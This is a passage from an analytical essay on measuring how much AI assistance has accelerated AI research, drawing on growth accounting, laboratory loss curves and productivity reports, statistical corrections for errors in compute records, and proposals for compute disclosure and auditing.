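It would be hard for AI to supply that much. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive, which is close to informal reports of about 12 times from the company's staff. Under Greenblatt's weights, a 10-fold gain for labour makes S about 3.5, well below the required 9. An acceleration of 1.4 would need a total of 3 to 5 times the old trend, which is much closer to 3.5. Either ideas get harder to find more slowly than this calibration implies, or the acceleration is smaller than 1.9, or a one-time change of method produced part of the acceleration.

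### Estimates that start from researchers' output

One way to avoid these problems is to estimate AI's effect on researchers directly, without using the growth of capability or training compute. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its staff contributed 8 times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

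Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much an 8-fold rise in code output increases researchers' productivity. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, they become about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). The estimate hardly changes if coding and other work are closer substitutes or stronger complements. If they are stronger complements, researchers shift time from coding to the other work that limits their progress, so an 8-fold rise in code output implies a more than 8-fold rise in coding speed.

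The estimate is more sensitive to how much code developers write per task. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa adjusted for a factor of 1.8, assumed that AI helps less with important code, and obtained a productivity gain of 1.8 to 2.1. The estimate also depends on headcount. Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the average per contributor would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, though Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

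With Greenblatt's weights, productivity gains of 1.8 to 2.8 correspond to an S of about 1.4 to 1.8. Using those values in the two splits gives an overall acceleration of 1.2 to 1.6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This range is closer to METR's figure of 1.4 than to 1.9. But the code data end in the second quarter, and AI agents have improved since. Kwa's calculation also leaves out any help from AI with designing experiments, interpreting results or writing. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the gain of 2.8 would become 3.2.

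Surveys give higher numbers but are weaker evidence. Anthropic staff reported a median 4-fold gain in output in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee worked four hours for each actual hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Its author considered a gain of that size very unlikely. Reviewing a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. Kwa recalls an earlier METR study in which developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by about 20 percent.

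Anthropic's estimates of its overall acceleration rose quickly during the year. In April it said that AI-driven acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling. By August it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

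The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at an acceleration of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but says those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Input errors can easily decide such a close case. If effective compute used to grow 12-fold a year, an unnoticed 1.2-fold increase in the yearly growth of training compute would account for 0.07 of the ratio, so only 1.98 of an acceleration of 2.05 would come from other causes.

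### The acceleration of 2024

The pace of AI progress nearly doubled once before, when AI systems could do little to help with research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began to grow 40 percent faster in October of that year. A later estimate with harder tasks, from *METR Time Horizons*, suggests that the time horizon grew about 3-fold a year before 2024 and then about 10-fold a year, which is 2.1 times as fast in log terms.

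This earlier episode is a useful test of the accounting. If, as in the illustration, training compute grew 4-fold throughout and algorithms at first improved 3-fold, a 1.9-fold acceleration again means that algorithmic progress became 3.0 times as fast. If research staff and compute had stayed on trend, the second layer would attribute the whole speed-up to AI assistance and put S at 3.0 or more. Almost nobody believes that AI systems tripled the pace of research in 2024.

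The likely cause was a change in how developers trained and ran their models. Epoch AI lists three changes within a few months of one another: more reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more compute spent on each answer. Progress did not accelerate on a fourth measure, an index of results from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and gives them no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at these conditions.

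*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of how much the new methods could add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. At 6.5 index points per log unit, that 22-point gain equals a 29-fold increase in effective compute.

No plausible error in the compute records would explain a gain that large. If reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 50 percent of training compute while pretraining stayed the same, total compute would only roughly double. The gain was so large because early reinforcement learning improved capability far more per FLOP than additional pretraining did. An analyst who assumes the same return to compute for both stages will attribute nearly all of this gain to the residual, even if the compute figures are exact.

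### Did reinforcement learning reach Anthropic late?

The acceleration at Anthropic might be a repeat of the 2024 acceleration, a year or more later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that its author has continued to update, made this argument after METR published its assessment. The 2024 acceleration at the frontier came mainly from OpenAI, whose models then took the lead. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025, when they show one of about the same size. This means that each company has sped up about twofold once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice. On this view, the same change in training can explain both breaks, so coding agents are not needed to explain Anthropic's.

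Epoch AI's scores support the point about 2024. OpenAI's best general model gained 2.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 22 points in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic gained 10.8 points in the 11 months from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 16.4 points in the 15 months to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's yearly rate therefore barely changed, from 11.5 to 12.9 points. Each score is uncertain by several points, but that is too small to hide an acceleration like OpenAI's.

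The scores also raise a problem for the argument. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering and scored 7.5 points above the company's best model from four months earlier. Anthropic's next gains were smaller, and its trend did not break until late in the year. The explanation therefore works only if large-scale reinforcement learning arrived late, even though the method itself did not.

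METR already allows for other causes in late 2025. Cotra argues that several things may have started the acceleration, but that AI assistance is now the main thing sustaining it. The boost from a one-time improvement in training should fade once the company has caught up. If progress stays fast after that, something else must be driving it. METR also had internal data on reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist lacked, so it could check whether growth in reinforcement learning matched the timing of the acceleration.

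But it is unclear when the catch-up should have ended. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. A one-year acceleration is consistent with both that forecast and AI assistance. If growth stays fast through 2027 while reinforcement learning's share of compute is no longer rising, that would favour AI assistance as the explanation.

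OpenAI increased its use of coding agents enormously during 2026, so if agents could double the pace of progress, its capability scores should have accelerated too. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the company's pretraining loss broke from its trend, but its scores on ECI and a second capability index, MCI, did not. This counts against the idea that agents speed up every laboratory that uses them, although OpenAI may have used them less effectively or may not yet have released the models that benefited.

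### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the trend changed in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before then and 0.156 per year afterwards. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

OpenAI did not publish how much compute it used to train each model, so nobody outside the company can calculate the residual, but the size of the acceleration is still informative. If each log unit of effective compute lowers loss by the same amount, a sevenfold acceleration means the log growth rate of effective compute rose sevenfold. If effective compute for pretraining had already been growing 12-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 46 million-fold a year, which is impossible. If it had been growing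 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be about 18-fold. The acceleration is so large mainly because OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved before.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the slow start and the sudden improvement without any help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model known as Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its pretraining problems, OpenAI could apply the accumulated research and train on a large stock of chips that it had not yet used for this purpose. gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for one or two larger training runs, and regards this account as the one that other explanations have to beat.

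Two years of unused research could account for the acceleration. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, that research amounts to a 9-fold gain, while effective compute growing 18-fold a year grows only 4.2-fold in six months. Even if effective compute had grown 2-fold a year before the break, it would need to grow 12-fold in the six months afterwards. The unused research and a 1.3-fold increase in training compute would together supply that growth. A line fitted to release dates counts research in the year OpenAI first uses it in a model, not the year its researchers do the work.

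Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5, which supports the view that OpenAI was partly returning to a scale it had tried before. A plot of OpenAI's best loss to date would therefore show some of the improvement a year before the break.

The measurements may exaggerate the break as well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer can fit more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. If OpenAI reported loss per token without correcting for this, the change would hide some of the earlier progress. If it hid a fall in loss of 0.05 over four years, for example, the earlier slope would drop from 0.035 to 0.022 a year, and the apparent acceleration would rise from 4.5-fold to 7-fold. OpenAI also acknowledges that its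 test sample is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

AI assistance may still have played a part. OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents heavily by the time GPT-6.2 appeared, and those agents may have helped solve the pretraining problems or combine the accumulated research. But delayed scaling would have produced a sharp break anyway, so the break alone is weak evidence for AI assistance.

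METR has since suggested that loss and capability moved differently because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, according to Techkoll. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Two models with the same loss, such as GPT-4o and o3, can therefore differ greatly in what they achieve. METR published this hypothesis in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

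Anthropic responded to OpenAI by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Both companies' losses fall over time, but the levels are not directly comparable because differences in tokenizers and test data change the scores. Each curve is more useful for comparing models from the same company. If reinforcement learning alone had caused Anthropic's acceleration, its pretraining loss should have stayed on its old trend after October 2025. A steeper fall would show that pretraining had sped up too, but we would need each model's training compute to tell how much of that came from better algorithms.

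## Ways to measure or reduce the bias

Researchers who train the models themselves don't have to estimate the compute. They can set it, change the algorithm or the data, and measure how much less compute the new version needs for the same result. They also decide which methods to combine with which amounts of compute, so developers' choices can't bias the comparison. The main drawback is that the experiments published so far have used less than a millionth as much compute as the leading models.

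### Testing algorithms one at a time

The comparison of Transformers with LSTMs was part of a larger attempt to reconstruct algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers at MIT varied one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) or the method of encoding word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

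The product of the separate gains implied that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale, but the measured figure was 7.9. The improvements evidently overlap, so a laboratory that multiplies separately tested gains could overstate its progress by almost a factor of three.

The researchers then trained each design at several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Removing the improvements made since 2017 barely changed how quickly the Transformer's loss fell with scale, so they helped about equally at every size. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM, however, grew from about 8-fold at an easy target loss to 29-fold at a harder one.

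The researchers identified a second change whose value depends on scale. A rule from 2020 was to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla study showed that developers should instead increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. The researchers used published formulas to calculate the gain from this change, assuming that developers had followed the earlier rule. They then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

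| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain, 2012–2023 | Share of the log gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total in log terms. The total amounts to 2.1-fold progress a year. It is a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. Better data, untested methods or errors in either study could explain the gap.

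Errors in compute records can't affect these results, but errors in the extrapolation can. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure depends on a trend continuing over a further 10,000-fold increase in compute. If the fitted exponent on compute were too high by 0.1, the extrapolated gain would be 2.5 times too large. When the researchers varied the difference between the two scaling trends by 25 percent in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the log gain.

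Poor tuning is another source of error. Every design needs suitable settings, such as the size of each training step, and researchers have published little on how to scale up LSTMs. Better settings might have narrowed the Transformer's lead. As a precedent, the MIT team mentions that researchers long believed an older optimizer, SGD, was inherently worse than its successor, Adam, for training Transformers. A later study found only a very small gap with the right settings.

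The experiments also left out datasets and tokenizers, and the researchers took the value of mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, from other studies. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many more techniques used in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that the MIT team did not test. The study ends in 2023 and all three models came out later, so the omission matters more for estimates of recent progress than for the historical reconstruction.

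### Separating data from models

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public dataset typical of that year. They trained models on combinations from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. A regression on past models could not replace this experiment, because recipes and datasets improved together in the historical record and their effects are hard to tell apart.

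Losses on different training data aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a 44-fold gain over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. In log terms, data accounts for 66 percent of the progress.

The gains from the recipe and the dataset were also largely independent. A model that added one effect for each explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. An analyst can therefore subtract data's contribution without knowing much about the recipe, at least at this scale.

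Patel and Han trained several copies of their models to reduce the noise in benchmark scores. But repeated training can't remove a bias towards particular tests. If the people who built the newer datasets selected text that resembles exam questions, the data will appear to have improved more than it would if tested on other tasks.

Scale could distort both numbers. A small model has little capacity to spare, so it benefits greatly when developers remove useless text. A large model can absorb more of all its training text, and training it repeatedly on a small, clean dataset gives worse results than training it on a larger dataset of lower average quality. The 12-fold gain from data may therefore be smaller for frontier models. Patel and Han also argue that much research on model design served to keep very large training runs from failing. An experiment with small models does not capture the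 benefit of that work.

The MIT study cites a comparison of datasets in larger runs, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most historical web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, but the best new one gained 10-fold. This range is too wide to settle what share of progress is due to data.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and the rules fix the data. Each record comes with its code and training logs. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach, who also led the MIT study, used these records to estimate algorithmic progress.

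Fixing the hardware removes most of the problems of estimating compute from outside. Contestants could still save time by using the chips more fully instead of reducing the number of operations. Gundlach had AI models estimate the operations behind each record and found that fuller use of the chips contributed only a factor of 1.1 over the whole competition. The rest of the roughly 30-fold gain came from needing fewer operations.

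He converts this to 1.6-fold a year by spreading the gain over the seven years since GPT-2. Contestants made all of the gain in about two years, and spreading it over those two years would give 5.5-fold a year. Seven years is the better choice for measuring progress in the field, because contestants could draw on everything published since 2019, but it would understate how fast the contestants themselves worked.

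Contestants can also win with tricks that work only for this model and this target. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. A second track with a model of about 350 million parameters shows similar but slightly smaller gains. This suggests that the gains mostly carry over to models three times the size, but it is little evidence about models thousands of times larger.

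Gundlach adds a gain from data, which he infers from later attempts to reproduce GPT-2. This raises the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, but the estimate again depends on uncertain compute records. OpenAI did not report how many passes GPT-2's training made over its text, and other researchers have given figures from 12 to 100. Gundlach assumes 10 and thinks the true number could be three times higher or lower, which would change the yearly rate by a factor of 1.17. He suspects that much of the apparent data gain came from using text better, with fewer repeated passes, and puts the gain from data quality alone at 2- to 4-fold, well below Patel and Han's figure.

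| Experiment | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---:|
| MIT study, at 10^18 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 1.6-fold |
| MIT study, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Model recipes and datasets combined, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| NanoGPT speedrun, data fixed | 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
| NanoGPT speedrun with the estimated gain from data | 2019–2026 | 2.2-fold |

These rates are all below the nearly 3-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from published models, and far below the 6-fold a year they later estimated from benchmark scores. Attenuation could produce a gap in this direction, but so could the small scale of the experiments and their omission of reinforcement learning and any methods that laboratories have kept secret. The gap therefore does not measure the bias in the other studies.

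### How often to remeasure efficiency

One careful experiment is enough to measure a method that saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but if that proportion grows with scale, the result goes out of date as models get larger.

The MIT researchers give an example in which nobody invents anything. A developer keeps training Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design and increases its compute 4.1-fold each year, in line with the historical trend. The developer's efficiency rises by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2-fold when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

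A measurement against an old baseline quickly becomes outdated. An LSTM comparison would be wrong by 13 percent after three months, 28 percent after six months and 63 percent after a year. To keep the error below 10 percent, a laboratory would have to repeat the test about every ten weeks. The error grows more slowly when the baseline is a recent model, because recent designs tend to scale in similar ways.

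Remeasuring also has to be done near the scale of the models in question. A laboratory whose next model will use 10^26 FLOP could train smaller versions with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of that compute, once with last year's methods and once with this year's. The six runs would use 22 percent as much compute as the full model. Dropping the largest pair would reduce this to 2 percent but leave a 100-fold extrapolation. Only laboratories with very large budgets can run such tests, and they have reasons to run them anyway, since a method that works well in small models may fail in large ones.

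When the advantage depends on scale, the laboratory can publish the gain at both last year's scale and this year's. In Davidson's example, those gains were 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold. Averaging them would hide how much the gain depends on scale.

### Dividing out a known error

Outsiders who can't run large experiments have to work with noisy records. Statistical corrections can remove some of the resulting bias if the analyst knows something about the errors.

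The methods can be compared using one example. Suppose capability rises by 16 points a year, compute grows 4-fold a year, and the return to compute, β, is 6.5 points. True algorithmic progress is then 3-fold a year. If models from the same year typically differ in compute by a factor of 2, and compute records are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the reliability ratio, λ, is 0.75. An uncorrected regression on compute and date estimates β at 4.8 points and algorithmic progress at 7.0-fold a year.

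An analyst who knows λ can divide the estimate of β by it. That restores the 6.5, and recalculating the residual gives 3-fold. In log units:

corrected progress = λ × (estimated progress + g_C) − g_C

The corrected estimate is sensitive to λ. It would be 2.2-fold if λ were 0.65 and 4.3-fold if λ were 0.85. The value of λ also has to describe the variation left after removing the time trend. Using the five-year figure of 0.96, which includes the trend, would lower the estimate only from 7.0-fold to 6.1-fold.

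Analysts can estimate λ by comparing outsiders' compute estimates with the published figures for models whose developers have disclosed them. Compute is probably easiest to estimate for these models, so the estimate of λ is likely to be too high and the correction too weak.

Dividing β by λ is a mistake if the records contain Berkson errors, which come from filling gaps with a standard assumption and don't shrink β. With a λ of 0.75, this correction would turn an accurate 3-fold estimate into a 1.6-fold one.

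### Using a second estimate as an instrument

With two independent estimates of each model's compute, an analyst doesn't need to know the size of the errors. Random errors in the first estimate are unrelated to errors in the second, so whatever the two have in common must be true variation. Statisticians call the second estimate an instrument. After removing time trends from all the variables:

β = (covariance of second estimate with capability) ÷ (covariance of second estimate with first estimate)

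In the example, the true variance of log compute is 0.48 and each estimate has an error variance of 0.16. The ordinary regression divides the covariance between recorded log compute and capability, 3.12, by the variance of the recorded figures, 0.64, which gives a slope of about 4.9. The instrument method divides 3.12 by the covariance of the two estimates instead. Because their errors are independent, this covariance equals the true variance, 0.48, and the result is the correct slope of 6.5.

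Averaging the two estimates would halve the error variance but not remove it, and the estimate of progress would still be 4.6-fold.

The method fails when both estimates depend on the same assumptions. Suppose an analyst calculates one figure from chips and training time and the other from parameters and tokens, but bases both on the same guess about the size of the developer's cluster. The shared error then counts as true variation.

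| Share of the error variance common to both estimates | Covariance of the two estimates | Estimated β | Estimated algorithmic progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.48 | 6.5 | 3.0-fold |
| A quarter | 0.52 | 6.0 | 3.7-fold |
| Half | 0.56 | 5.6 | 4.6-fold |
| All | 0.64 | 4.8 | 7.0-fold |

In the bottom row, the two estimates agree perfectly for every model and the correction has no effect. Two outside estimates can therefore agree closely because both are accurate or because one is a copy of the other. Nesov's two estimates for Opus 4 agreed well, but he later lowered both.

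Better pairs of compute estimates draw on different evidence, such as a developer's statement about model size and training text for one and a data centre's electricity use for the other. The price that customers pay for a model is not a suitable third source. It partly reflects compute, since larger models cost more to run, but developers can also charge more for a model because it is better. Price is therefore related to capability through more than compute, and using it would make β too high.

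The instrument method is also less precise. In the example, its standard error is at least a third larger than the ordinary regression's, which matters in a sample of twenty or thirty leading models. It corrects only β, so any drift in the records still ends up in the residual. Comparing the growth of two independent series can at least show that one is drifting, as with the estimates of 4.5-fold and 3.2-fold growth in OpenAI's computing capacity.

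### Adding noise and extrapolating back

In simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), the analyst adds random noise to the compute records, reruns the regression, and repeats this with different amounts of noise. The estimates of β shrink as the noise grows. The analyst then extends this trend backward, past the error level of the original data to zero error, to get an estimate corrected for the bias.

The original records in the example give a β of 4.8. Adding noise with the same variance as the existing error lowers it to 3.9, and adding noise with twice that variance lowers it to 3.2. A quadratic curve through these three points gives 6.2 at zero error, which implies 3.4-fold progress. A straight line through the first two gives only 5.8, which implies 4.0-fold progress. In a simple regression, the reciprocal of the estimate changes linearly with the variance of the added noise, so extrapolating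 the reciprocal to zero error recovers 6.5 exactly.

SIMEX has no advantage over dividing by λ in such a simple case. It is more useful when there is no short formula for the bias, as with the equation Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024, which has separate exponents for parameters and data. An analyst could also add larger errors for closed models than for open ones.

To use SIMEX, the analyst still has to know how large the errors are. If the records are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 but the analyst believes the factor is 1.3, even a perfect extrapolation lowers the estimate only from 7.0-fold to 4.9-fold. SIMEX also can't correct drift, because the noise it adds is random and drift is not.

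### Stating the uncertainty of every figure

An analyst can treat each model's true compute as unknown and give it a range, narrow for DeepSeek-V3 and wide for a closed model, instead of using the single figure that a database usually lists. A Bayesian model then estimates the true compute figures, β and algorithmic progress together, so the final result includes the uncertainty about compute.

This approach can use incomplete information. For example, Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models rules out many combinations of high values. If the analyst believes the same mistaken assumption affected the estimates for several models, evidence about one model also changes the estimates for the others.

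Such links between errors can matter more than the size of the errors. Suppose an analyst compares ten models from one year with ten from two years later, and each compute figure is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they mostly average out, and the typical error in yearly compute growth is a factor of 1.17. A 3-fold residual would then range from about 2.6 to 3.5. If each year's ten models instead share one error, the typical error in growth is a factor of 1.63, and the residual's range widens to about 1.8 to 4.9.

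Whether the model attributes a sudden jump in capability to compute or to algorithms depends on its other assumptions. If the analyst assumes that algorithms improve smoothly, the jump will look like unrecorded compute, but if the analyst assumes that compute grows smoothly, it will look like an algorithmic breakthrough. This choice could largely determine the answer to a question such as whether AI assistance has sped up research. Running the model under each assumption would show whether it does.

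Analysts who don't trust any particular description of the errors can report bounds. The reverse regression gives bounds for random errors in compute, but not for drift. Analysts can also calculate the residual at the extremes of each input. For example, if the yearly gain is 16 points, β is between 5.2 and 7.8, and compute growth is between 4-fold and 6-fold, the residual is between 1.3-fold and 5.6-fold, with a central value of 2.4-fold. This range is wide, but it holds for any pattern of errors within those limits.

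None of these methods corrects for developers choosing their compute to suit their algorithms.

### The data that would help most

Better data would reduce the bias more than any correction would. The table ranks the missing figures by how much they could change a year's estimate, using the examples from earlier sections.

| Data | Estimate affected | Possible error in one year |
|---|---|---:|
| Training compute of each model, by stage | Algorithmic progress | Factor of 2 |
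| Size of the experiments that laboratories run | AI speed-up | Factor of 2 |
| Spending on data | Algorithmic progress | Factor of 1.4 |
| Research staff by role and seniority | AI speed-up | Factor of 1.4 |
| Research compute, with AI assistants counted separately | AI speed-up | Factor of up to 1.4 |
| Efficiency of the same algorithms at several scales | Algorithmic progress | Factor of 1.3 |

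Training compute is the first thing to measure better, because errors in it pass in full into estimates of algorithmic progress and then into S, the AI speed-up factor. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, along with the compute used after pretraining. They name three major unknowns: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories; how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and AI assistants; and how much AI models contribute directly to research.

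Most of the remaining items are also on their list. They want staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, and figures over time for the compute used for experiments and for running AI models. A laboratory could also publish its total research spending with its own price index, since no existing index suits a budget in which compute gets cheaper but salaries don't.

Even complete records of inputs would leave the weights in the research production equation uncertain. The best way to find them would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, but this would be expensive. As a cheap alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Answers of 1.4, 1.4 and 2 would imply a weight of about a half for each input. Answers of 1.1, 1.1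 and 2 would imply that neither input is much use without more of the other. Managers' guesses may be no more reliable than researchers' estimates of their own productivity, so the method is better suited to detecting this kind of bottleneck than to measuring the weights.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discussed what additional data would help explain why OpenAI's loss curve steepened in early 2026. Training compute for each of the 13 models would probably help most, because it would distinguish between the competing explanations. gw attributes the steepening to two years of accumulated research followed by larger training runs. If that is right, efficiency at a given amount of compute should have jumped once, with the model known as Spud, and then gone back to improving at its old pace. If AI assistance is the main cause, efficiency should have kept improving faster with each later model.

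Measuring loss per character of text instead of per token would remove the effect of OpenAI's change of tokenizer. If a new tokenizer fits 10 percent more text into each token, an equally good model has a 10 percent higher loss per token but the same loss per character.

### Logging every workload

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a laboratory could account for all of its compute. The records are intended to verify a slowdown in which companies would agree to move chips from improving AI to other uses, but they would also provide much of the data that growth accounting lacks.

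The company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the hours, the type of chip, the person or program responsible, and the model or data involved. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and use both AI and human reviewers to decide which jobs help make AI more capable. It would then publish how it divided its compute, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion rates, an estimate of its errors, and descriptions of a random sample of projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the report.

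Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand a company trying to cheat, which might rent unreported chips elsewhere or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat. That figure is a projection for a system they are proposing.

An error of 6 percent would be small for most purposes here. In the worst case, the estimate of research compute is 6 percent too low in one year and 6 percent too high in the next, which overstates growth by a factor of 1.13. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.45, S would then be about 5 percent too low. A constant error would have no effect. But comparing consecutive two-week reports would be a mistake, because the same worst case repeated every two weeks would compound to a 23-fold error in a year.

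The public report would need more categories to be useful for estimating S. The proposed category for capabilities research combines experiments, final training runs, data generation and the AI assistants that help with all of them. The underlying logs could separate these, since they would record which agent started each job. Anthropic has already published a figure for AI-driven research, but it covers only one week.

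Even with logs of chip-hours, an analyst would still need utilisation figures to calculate training compute in FLOP, and the conversion into H100 equivalents would still depend on whether the company compares chips by speed, precision or memory.

### Why laboratories keep the figures secret

Laboratories mainly fear that disclosure would help their competitors. Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing OpenAI's losses gives rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand", though Pachocki thought shared safety measures justified doing so. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the redactions in METR's assessment. The concern is plausible, because a rival that knew a model's compute and capability could work out how good its developer's methods were and whether they were worth trying to copy.

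Kaplan acknowledges that labs rarely share such data, but he published Anthropic's loss curve less than two weeks after OpenAI's appeared. A company may be more willing to disclose a figure once a competitor has.

Growth accounting also doesn't require full disclosure, because an analyst who wants only growth rates doesn't need absolute levels. A laboratory could report that its 2026 model used 20 times as much compute as its 2024 model, which is 4.5-fold growth a year, without revealing either figure. Similarly, Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish their models' losses, and would accept scores that can't at first be compared between companies, because the trend within each model family matters most.

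A series of ratios protects the levels only while every level stays secret. If the compute of one model leaks, or outsiders can estimate it well, anyone can calculate the rest. A laboratory that considers this too risky could publish after a year's delay or let an auditor calculate the residual from its private records. The delay would make the figures less useful for detecting an acceleration as it happens. The auditor's result would arrive sooner, but outsiders would have to trust it, as they now must trust the redacted parts of METR's assessment.
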